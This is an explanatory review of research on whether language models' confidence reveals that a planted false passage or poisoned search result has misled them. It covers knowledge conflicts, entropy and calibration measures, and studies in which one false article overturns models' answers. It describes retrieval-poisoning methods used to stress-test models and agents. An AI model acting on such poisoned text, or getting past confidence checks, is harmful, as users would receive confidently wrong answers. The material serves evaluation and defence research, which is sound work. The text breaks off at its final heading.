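# Whether a Language Model's Confidence Shows When a False Passage Has Misled It

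## What is being asked, and how confidence is measured

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Its answer to a factual question can come from its memory, meaning what it can answer from training alone, or from other text in the prompt, which in many products is a set of search results. If that text supports a wrong answer, models often repeat that answer, even on questions they get right without the text. Researchers have asked whether the model's confidence changes measurably when this happens, because a system could use such a change to decide when to withhold an answer or send it to a person for checking.

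In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. Given only the question, the model correctly answered Xavier Becerra. Lai and Huang then added a fluent, invented news passage that supported a different answer, and told the model to check the passage's reliability and either answer from it or abstain. The model gave the false answer. A misled answer is a wrong answer that a model takes from a false passage when it answers the same question correctly without the passage.

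Such answers are common. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered facts in reference documents for 1,294 questions. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

### Memory and passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks passages that look relevant to the question, and the system pastes them into the prompt. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, write the probability of an answer as

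P(y | x, R) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, R)

where x is the question, R the set of passages and yₜ the answer's t-th token. Without R, the same formula describes the model answering from memory. Question and passages enter it in the same way, as text that comes before the answer, so the resulting probabilities carry no label for where a token came from. The passage need not even be false to do harm. In one of their examples, about a duet with the singer Reba McEntire, Gemma2-9B named the right partner from one passage and wrong partners from two others, which merely described other duets.

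Testing what is in a model's memory requires a separate step. Lai and Huang ask each question once without a passage and count it as known if the answer is right. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, sample 15 answers and require more than 60% of them to be right, to reduce the chance of counting a lucky guess as knowledge. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, repeat an example of such luck from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

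Crossing memory with passage gives four cases.

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Both support the right answer | A misled answer is possible |
| **Memory wrong** | The passage can correct the model | Neither supports the right answer |

A knowledge conflict, in which passage and memory disagree, can arise in every cell but the top left. An example from Wu and colleagues covers both cells of the bottom row. They asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders, which is 30 mg according to their reference. Without a document, the model answered 20 mg. With the true document, it corrected its answer to 30 mg. With a document altered to 45 mg, it copied the false figure, but this does not count as being misled because its answer from memory was already wrong. With a document altered to 300 mg, it answered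 20 mg again.

Some wrong answers given after a false passage do not repeat its claim. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of three small models, reports that 59.6% of the answers given after a misleading passage repeated the false name planted in the passage, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% were right.

### The signals

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts confidence signals into four families, based on whether they use token probabilities, agreement among several outputs, the model's internal states, or the model's own assessment of its answer.

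Token probability is the simplest measure of confidence. At every step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example the average is −0.34, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.71 per token. For multiple-choice questions, Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to one.

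Zhou and colleagues illustrate the worry by asking Qwen2.5-7B who is president of the United States. Without added text, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. Given a sentence claiming that someone named Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump" with higher logits. The example is only suggestive, because adding the same amount to every logit raises them all without changing the probabilities. But their larger experiments also found that misled answers are often confident.

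Entropy measures uncertainty across all the possible answers, not just the chosen one. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each answer, and it grows with uncertainty. Two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while two at 0.5 each give 0.69. Entropy computed over strings of words overstates the uncertainty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers.

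Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove that fault by computing entropy over meanings. They sample ten answers to the same prompt and put two answers in one group if each entails the other, a judgement they leave to a language model. In the version that needs no access to token probabilities, the share of answers in a group serves as its probability:

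SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) = (answers in group c) / (all sampled answers)

Suppose a model is asked a question from Lai and Huang about the caucus that the members of Congress Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Of ten sampled answers, seven mean "America First Caucus", the correct answer, two mean "Freedom First Caucus" and one means something else. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, which is therefore 0.80. With ten answers, semantic entropy can range from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all have different meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by that maximum, which gives 0.35 here.

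The formula does not account for whether an answer is true, so ten samples that all repeat "Freedom First Caucus" from a false passage score 0, the same as ten samples that all give the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues measure P(True) by putting the question and a proposed answer back into the prompt, asking whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and taking the probability the model gives to (A). With no worked examples in the prompt, the values tended to be near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its own sampled answers also improved it on short-answer tasks. They also trained a related score, P(IK), for "I know", which estimates, before the model has proposed any answer, whether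 it will get the question right.

Stated confidence is simpler still. It is a number, often from 0 to 100, that the model writes when asked how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers do not reveal token probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers collect such a vector h for many answers, label each answer, and fit weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, predicts the label. What the score means depends on the label. Zhou and colleagues label each answer by whether it was right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question, so a perfect probe would rate ten identical wrong answers as certain.

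Most of these signals can measure confidence either before or after the model sees the passage. Prior confidence is the model's confidence in the answer it gives without any passage, and answer confidence is its confidence in the answer it gives with the passage in the prompt. The two can differ widely on the same question.

### Calibration is not ranking

A signal is well calibrated if its values match accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. If half the answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.5, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

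AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.67.

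Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe across 30 combinations of task and model. They left out the passages that came with some of their datasets because the models made too few errors to study when given them, so these averages provide little evidence about false passages. In the survey by Kang and colleagues, the stated confidence of Llama-3 8B had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia questions but only 0.58 on school mathematics. Unprompted hedging is weaker still, with an AUROC of 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026).

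A model can do well on one measure and fail on the other. Grimbly's example is a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. Its ECE is close to zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar case in practice. Qwen2-VL's stated and internal confidence looked the same in a calibration diagram, but their AUROCs for catching errors in the same predictions were 0.49 and 0.92, respectively. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the reverse, models with strong ranking and high calibration error.

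Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Anyone with labelled data can rescale a model's confidence scores to match its accuracy, but rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC. Grimbly tested this on exam questions in African languages. A model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the questions, and recalibration lowered the ECE without raising that share. Good ranking is therefore the first property to look for in a confidence score meant to catch misled answers.

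### Three targets

An AUROC means little unless the reader knows what counts as a positive case. Researchers studying false passages have used at least three definitions, and they have not always noted when they switched from one to another.

*Predicting susceptibility* means identifying, before the model sees any passage, the questions on which a passage would readily change its answer. The natural signal is prior confidence, which is the model's confidence in its answer before it reads a passage. Formal susceptibility scores instead measure how far the model's answer distribution moves across many passages.

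*Detecting influence* means identifying the answers that a passage changed. GPT-4o's change from 20 to 30 mg counts as a positive case, even though the passage improved the answer.

*Detecting error* means identifying wrong answers, whatever their cause. These include many plain guesses as well as answers misled by a false passage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Repeated sampling exposes such guesses because the answers vary. It is much less informative when the model has learned the right answer but a passage supplies a single false one, since the model may repeat the false answer each time.

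A signal can score well across all wrong answers even if it fails completely on the misled ones. Suppose a tenth of wrong answers are misled, and the signal separates these from right answers no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5, but separates the other wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.9. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which would suggest a good detector. So a high score for detecting error is weak evidence about misled answers unless someone has tested those separately. Zhou and colleagues, for example, motivate their probes with misleading passages, but their main comparison of probes with other signals uses general trivia, truthfulness and mathematics questions.

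### Confidence about the text and about the world

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. "Oliver Trump" correctly answers the question of whom the passage names as the winner, but not the question of who actually won. A high probability on those tokens could reflect confidence about either question, and the prompt largely determines which one the model is answering.

To simulate a RAG system, Zhou and colleagues used a prompt adapted from Microsoft's documentation that told the model to "Answer ONLY with the facts listed in the list of sources below." A model that then repeats a false passage with near certainty is following instructions, and its confidence is justified. Some answers that look like confident errors in such experiments may therefore be cases of the model doing what it was told.

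Jeripity Venkata (2026) makes the distinction explicit in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* When eight models had to answer only from a false document, they followed it 97.8% of the time on average and never gave the true answer, so the paper treats their confidence ratings in that condition as confidence in the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), changing only how the task was framed lowered the rate of following the passage from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%.

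On the health department question, o4-mini kept the right answer when it was given the same false passage but told to settle conflicts by the answer it believed correct. Across 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, it adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time under that instruction and 87.0% of the time under the instruction that asked for a check but gave the passage priority.

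Whether following a false passage counts as a failure depends on the test. Lai and Huang point out that FaithEval, a benchmark of faithfulness to supplied text, rewards a model for following a passage that contradicts world knowledge, whereas their own benchmark always treats the factual answer as correct. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) instead estimates separately whether a claim follows from the passage and whether it is true. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has the model write out what the context supports, what its own knowledge supports, and whether they conflict.

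Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world. But if the false passage is still in the prompt when the model judges its answer, "true" may again mean "supported by the passage".

This work has led to four views of the problem. The most pessimistic is that confidence in the final answer gives no warning, because a false passage can make a model as certain as a true one does. The second is that confidence is useful earlier, before the model reads the passage, because it predicts which answers the passage will sway. The third is that the difference between running the model with and without the passage shows the passage's influence. The fourth is that the warning is in the model's activations, which still register the conflict after the output no longer shows it.

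## Answer probabilities after reading a false passage

A model's confidence in its answer may give no warning that a false passage has misled it, because a passage that names one answer should make that answer likely whether or not the passage is true. If a false passage is as clear as a true one, a misled answer should have about the same probability as a right answer taken from a true passage, and no probability threshold could separate the two. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing a model's uncertainty with and without added text.

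### Right answers that turn wrong

Zhou and colleagues tracked how models' answers to individual questions changed. They used HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and Natural Questions, which collects questions from Google searches. Both datasets supply true supporting passages. For the false condition, they sampled 2,000 HotpotQA and 1,000 Natural Questions items and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to support a plausible wrong answer. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, a model built mainly for Arabic. Each model gave 15 answers per question with no passage, 15 with a true one and 15 with a false one, and GPT-4.1 mini marked them against the reference answer.

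With the 60% threshold described earlier, a question counted as mostly right if at least ten of its 15 answers were right. It counted as mostly wrong if at most five were right (fewer than 40%). Questions with six to nine right answers fell into neither group.

The share of right answers per question clustered near 100% after a true passage and near zero after a false one, so the models rarely alternated between the answer in memory and the answer in the passage.

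Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that the models mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one. In all three models, uncertainty scores fell and became less spread out after the false passage. They should have risen and become more spread out if they reflected the conflict between the passage and the models' earlier answers. Gemma3-12B had the lowest and least spread-out scores after the false passage. Fanar1-9b's average fell only modestly, though its scores also became less spread out. Uncertainty also fell when a true passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, so a fall in uncertainty did not show whether a passage had corrected a model or misled it.

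In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeat the test with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on Natural Questions only. The model's uncertainty stayed roughly the same after the false passage, which they interpret as a sign of better calibration. This is better than growing more certain, but the model went from mostly right to mostly wrong on these questions, and its uncertainty score gave no warning of the change.

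### Weaknesses in the score and the sample

The uncertainty in this experiment is not computed from answer probabilities. Zhou and colleagues worked from the logits and counted a higher logit as more evidence for a token. They take the K highest logits at a given step, a₁ to a_K, with sum a₀, and compute two scores from them:

EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

AU = −Σ (aₖ / a₀) (ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1))

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) represents a lack of evidence and falls as the logits grow. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) represents competition between tokens and is highest when they share the evidence evenly. The symbol ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so AU is roughly the entropy of the shares aₖ/a₀. The main result concerns EU.

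Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 20 and 18. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits and gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. EU is 2/(21 + 19) = 0.050. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers EU by a third, to 2/(31 + 29) = 0.033. The usual training objective for language models depends only on the probabilities, so it does not tie the overall level of the logits to the amount of evidence. A longer prompt or a different answer format might shift that level, which could explain some of the fall in EU after a false passage.

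AU hardly changes in the example, from 0.679 to 0.684, but it has a different fault. The formula converts logits of 20 and 18 into a split of 53% to 47%, although the model gives the first token more than seven times the probability of the second.

Zhou and colleagues score a whole answer by averaging its ten lowest token scores. They found this the most indicative of the measures they tried, but it uses the tokens the model is most certain about. In their example "Oliver Trump is the president of the United States", only the name is in doubt, and the words after it are easy to predict in any condition. An average that favours those easy words may be a poor measure of the model's confidence in the name.

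The prompts differed too. The prompt without a passage asked for a direct and concise answer, while the one with a passage also asked for a citation, set a 15-word limit and told the model to use only the supplied sources. That last instruction alone can justify confidence in a false answer.

The choice of questions also biases the comparison towards confident answers. According to the appendix, false passages were written only for questions the model had consistently answered right, and the comparison keeps only those it got mostly wrong after reading. A question with eight right answers and seven wrong ones after reading was dropped, although uncertainty is most likely to have risen in such cases. The bias is limited because the answers given without a passage had to pass a similar threshold. Still, the results cover only false passages that succeeded almost completely, and they don't show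 how often a less persuasive passage made a model less certain.

The clustering of right-answer probabilities near zero is the more reliable finding, because it comes from counting answers rather than from logits. Once a false passage had misled the model, asking it again seldom produced the right answer. This result was enough for Zhou and colleagues to switch from measuring output uncertainty to probing the model's activations.

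### Five conditions for retrieved documents

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) proposed five conditions that a good uncertainty measure should meet when a document is added to the prompt. They tested seven measures against these conditions, using Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B on about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, with ten sampled answers per question. The documents came from several search methods. For comparison, they also used a relevant document and a randomly drawn, irrelevant one for each question.

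The table shows Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy in each condition on PopQA, a dataset of questions about people and things that are often obscure. The documents come from BM25, a standard keyword search, except in the last row, where they are random.

| Answer after reading | Document | Uncertainty should | Without document | With document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Supports it | Fall | 3.78 | 3.21 |
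| Same | Contradicts it | Rise | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| Different | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 4.89 | 3.02 |
| Different | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| Same | Irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 | 4.32 |

These values exceed 2.30, the maximum for ten samples under Farquhar and colleagues' formula, because Soudani and colleagues compute semantic entropy differently. They take −ln of each meaning group's total probability and average the results, giving every group the same weight.

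Reference answers mostly determined which row a question belonged to. The fourth row therefore contains the questions that the model answered correctly without the document and incorrectly with it. Their semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55, when it should have risen. Another of the seven measures, a graded count of the distinct meanings among the ten sampled answers, also fell, from 2.6 to 1.4, which means the answers became more alike.

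Even a random document, which contains no evidence about the answer, could make a model more certain. Across all PopQA questions, the semantic entropy of Llama2-chat averaged 4.86 without a document, 4.37 with a random one and 3.45 with one retrieved by BM25. For Mistral-7B, a random document lowered the average from 5.66 to 3.73.

Answer length is one possible explanation. The prompt with a document limited answers to ten tokens, while the prompt without one set no limit. Predictive entropy, the simplest of the seven measures, is the average of −ln P over the sampled answers, where P in the paper's basic formula is the product of the token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 1.05, and five such tokens give 0.53, so shortening an answer can halve the score without making any token more probable. The count of distinct meanings does not use these products, so length probably doesn't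 explain the whole effect.

For these conditions, Soudani and colleagues assume that every document is trustworthy and free of contradictions. Under that assumption, an answer that changes from right to wrong has moved away from what the document supports, whereas an answer misled by a false passage has moved towards it. Judged by the document alone, a misled answer belongs in the third row, where uncertainty should fall, so a measure that met all five conditions would report greater confidence when a false passage had misled the model. The measurements show that answers can go wrong while uncertainty falls, but they do not isolate the effect of a false claim, because some of the documents behind the fourth row may only have distracted the model.

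The results also vary more than the paper's summary suggests. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose from 0.95 to 1.33 for Llama2-chat and from 0.79 to 1.17 for Mistral-7B when answers changed from right to wrong with a BM25 document. Semantic entropy rose in 55% of Llama2-chat's right-to-wrong cases on TriviaQA but in only 29% on PopQA, where the documents came from a different search method. Random documents also raised both models' average predictive entropy on TriviaQA.

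A detector that sees only the final answer has to rank answers by their uncertainty after the model has read the document, so a fall in uncertainty is also the wrong test for it. In the table, uncertainty averaged 3.55 for answers that had turned wrong, 3.21 for those that stayed right and 3.02 for those that the document had corrected. All three groups had become more certain, but the wrong answers remained less certain than the right ones. Across all errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 on PopQA, 0.67 on Natural Questions and 0.73 on TriviaQA. (A correction that Soudani and colleagues derive from their conditions raises these figures, but it also needs the model's answer without the document.) Answer confidence is therefore a weak signal of error under ordinary retrieval. The remaining question is whether any of that signal survives when the document itself supports the error.

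### Probability as fit with the passage

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model's confidence shows when a false passage has misled it. Ansari and Agrahari measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p over an answer's tokens, so less probable answers have higher perplexity. They counted an answer as positive if it contained a claim that the retrieved passages did not support. They had a model change one detail in an answer, such as a name or a date, and matched altered and unaltered answers by length. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two datasets.

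That is strong performance, but on a task that is nearly the opposite of the one needed here. The false passage fully supports a misled answer, so a detector of unsupported claims should not flag it. If the model answered correctly from memory despite the passage, the same detector could flag the correct answer.

The score can even rank answers in the wrong order when the passages lack a needed fact. Given only the top search result, models often filled in the missing fact from memory, producing answers that were fluent and probable but unsupported. In two combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.29 and 0.20, which means that unsupported answers usually looked more certain than supported ones, though the lower figure rests on only seven supported answers. Adding a second passage raised both figures to about 0.75. Ansari and Agrahari conclude that the same score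 can mean different things depending on what the passages contain.

Errors that arise naturally are harder to detect from answer probabilities than planted ones. On 875 answers that people had checked for unsupported claims, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.58. *INTRYGUE* (2026) similarly reports that the highest token entropy in an answer overlapped heavily between supported and unsupported answers.

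Passages too vague to settle a question also produce confident errors. In *CLADE* (2026), researchers edited pages to name only the answer's broad category, without adding anything false. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave their wrong guesses an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. Confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72, down from 0.73 to 0.87 when the page named the answer.

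How often a model answers rather than abstains follows the same pattern. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* explicitly instructed the three small models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when none of the five passages contained the answer, but 41.6% when one of the five supported a wrong answer. A false passage meets the instruction's condition for answering because it contains enough information to give an answer, even though that answer is wrong. However, few of these were misled answers in the strict sense, because the models got only 12% of the questions right without passages.

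### True and false evidence compared

The best test of the pessimistic view would compare answer confidence after true and false versions of the same text. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 clinical questions, each with reports of the relevant trials, and replaced the treatment throughout the question and reports with an invented word, another medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The model had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or choose "uncertain".

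In one trial of pain relief for children with ear infections, the word "hammer" replaced the drug's name. After 48 hours, 7% of the children in the hammer group were still in pain, compared with 25% of those given a placebo. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model that reasons before it answers, went through these figures, concluded that a hammer relieves pain better than a placebo, and expressed confidence in that conclusion.

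Mo and colleagues calculated the probability OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave each option before it wrote anything. Without the trial reports, the model spread its probability broadly over the options. With them, it put most of the probability on one option and almost none on "uncertain". They also measured the probability of the chosen answer in four models, including HuatuoGPT and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The median was above 0.9 even when they prompted the models to be sceptical, and the probabilities were nearly the same for real treatments, hammers and mustard gas.

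That similarity is the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view, because a threshold can barely separate values that are so close. But it is a limited test of misled answers. The questions begin with words such as "Given these studies", so a confident answer may accurately report what the studies found. A model also cannot have learned a correct answer about an invented drug, although it has learned plenty that counts against a hammer curing earache.

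Model size made little difference. Mo and colleagues measured how much more often each of nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-405B, chose "uncertain" after the replacement, under the sceptical prompt. The average increase was below 13 percentage points for every model, and Llama-3.1-405B behaved much like models a fiftieth of its size. These models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and most of the probability measurements come from models with about 7 billion parameters.

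The reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think was a partial exception, because the trial reports made it slightly less certain and raised the probability of "uncertain", though "higher" remained the most probable option. But this measurement also came before the model had written any reasoning, so it does not show that reasoning helped. HuatuoGPT's high probabilities were for answers it gave after reasoning.

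### Confident wording

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false and the rest were true. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without passages.

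| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the top row, where all the passages were supposed to be true, GPT-4o still lost a surprisingly high 28 of its 74 right answers. It lost 42 when all the passages were false, so the false passages account for a net increase of only 14. Yigit-Sert suggests that the true passages, which an automatic search had selected from Wikipedia, were sometimes noisy or incomplete.

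The study also reports large "confidence inflation", which measures how assertively wrong answers are worded rather than their probabilities. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer by hand, giving 0 to a hedged answer, 1 to a neutral one and 2 to an assertive one. Confidence inflation is the average rating of wrong answers in a given condition minus their average rating with true passages. With three false passages, it was 1.61 for GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

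No rating can exceed 2, so GPT-4o's wrong answers after true passages must have averaged below 0.4, and at least six in ten of them must have been hedged. Some may have been non-answers, because the study counted any answer that didn't state the right fact as wrong. Much of the measured inflation may therefore be the difference between failing to answer and giving a definite wrong answer. The false passages could also have influenced the wording of the answers directly, because the prompt used to generate the passages specified a confident, encyclopedic tone.

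The ratings show that a reader would have little sign that a false passage had misled the model. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, a model first answered about 86 billion, the accepted estimate. After reading false passages, it answered "approximately 97 billion" in an otherwise similar sentence.

### When uncertainty rises

Wrong answers were less assertive when the prompt contained two true passages alongside the false one, with confidence inflation lower at 1.17 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that a model's uncertainty may respond to disagreement within the prompt, even if it does not respond when the prompt disagrees with the model's memory.

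*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures token entropy as Qwen3-4B reasons step by step to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. When some of the examples were corrupted to conflict with the rest, average token entropy rose from 0.095 to 0.116. The standard deviations were 0.024 and 0.022, slightly larger than the rise. If they describe the spread across questions and the values are roughly bell-shaped, entropy would distinguish corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.74. That would be useful for detecting conflicting examples, but it would not measure how well entropy detects wrong answers.

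A single false passage can also be internally inconsistent. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports that models given a misleading passage abstained on 81.7% of HotpotQA questions but only 52.4% of Natural Questions items. The likely reason it gives is that HotpotQA questions link several facts, and replacing one name often breaks the links between them, so the model may notice the inconsistency. A Natural Questions passage usually stays coherent after the same replacement. If this explanation is right, a carefully written false passage would give the model no inconsistency to notice.

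Confidence is also unreliable when the prompt mixes true and false passages. *NOVA* (2026) added false passages to true ones for Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and measured the confidence each model stated. Calibration became substantially worse in both, even though the right answer was still in the prompt.

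## Stated confidence, and whether calibration training mends it

A model's stated confidence is often the only kind a user can see. It could in principle be more useful than answer probability, because a model can compare several sources, reason about which to believe, and then report a low number for an answer whose words were easy to predict. Developers can also train stated confidence directly.

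### One false article in an invented world

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave six OpenAI models an invented internet to search. They used GPT-5 to generate four worlds, with their own laws, companies and court cases, and 15,476 articles on 77 websites. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility, but several independent articles supported each true claim. To rule out answers from memory, they asked GPT-5 every question four times without search and dropped those it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

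The models could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Their prompt included a warning that articles might contain errors or fabrications, and advice to cross-check. They had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The only change in the adversarial condition was one false article at the top of the first search's results. Each model answered each question ten times per condition, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers.

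| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question in the ordinary condition and 6.61 in the adversarial one, so the contradiction prompted little extra searching. Stated confidence stayed high while accuracy collapsed, and calibration error rose in every model that could do the task at all.

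One question asks for the maximum penalty for running an unlicensed autonomous agent in financial markets under a fictional 2026 law. At least four articles give $2.5 million per violation. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an invented study, and claims that $2.5 million comes from an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

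People did far better, scoring 98% in the ordinary condition and 93% in the adversarial one on 50 questions from one world, using the same search tool. This shows that the questions were answerable, but the comparison is rough. Annotators answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. 93% of 50 is also not a whole number, so the scoring must have been more complicated than one mark per question.

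Because the worlds are invented, the models had no correct answer in memory and could catch the false article only by comparing it with the others. None of these errors is therefore a misled answer in the strict sense. Calibration error has to rise if confidence stays the same while accuracy falls by 47 points, so the rise alone doesn't show whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Shah and Ozgur do not report AUROC, which would measure this, so GPT-5 may still have been somewhat less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

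GPT-5 was well calibrated on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of calibration, where it was right 77% of the time and had an ECE of 0.067. This calibration evidently does not carry over to answering from search results with a false article at the top.

### Newer models

Synthetic Web tested models that are no longer current, including GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), but later models lose as much accuracy to a single false document. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses 100 tasks that a search agent can solve only by piecing together records such as supplier directories and delivery logs. Adding one document that states a wrong answer outright cut accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The test favours the false document, because no true document states the right answer directly. However, the agents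 often retrieved true records and still gave the false document's answer.

Even a strong model usually repeats a false record when nothing in its context contradicts it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the code assigned to a made-up item and let it abstain. The model gave the planted wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool result contained it and in all 60 when plain text did. In a separate run, Opus 5 also had a tool for checking the code against a reliable source. It used the tool every time and never gave the wrong code. The two runs differed in other ways, but they suggest that access to a second source matters more than caution.

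Neither study measured confidence. *DRNOISE* recorded answers and searches, and Bronder counted codes and abstentions. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests search agents on questions whose evidence is hard to find. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for almost all its answers, which leaves little room for ranking them by confidence, whatever causes the errors. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. Across models from six labs, about half of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80, under a provisional scoring that reduced this share.

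Confidence can also rise while accuracy barely changes. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which stated confidence rose by 23.6 points, to 69.2, when a wrong answer came first. Accuracy went from 32.5% to 34.0%.

### Tone and self-ratings in a poisoned rulebook

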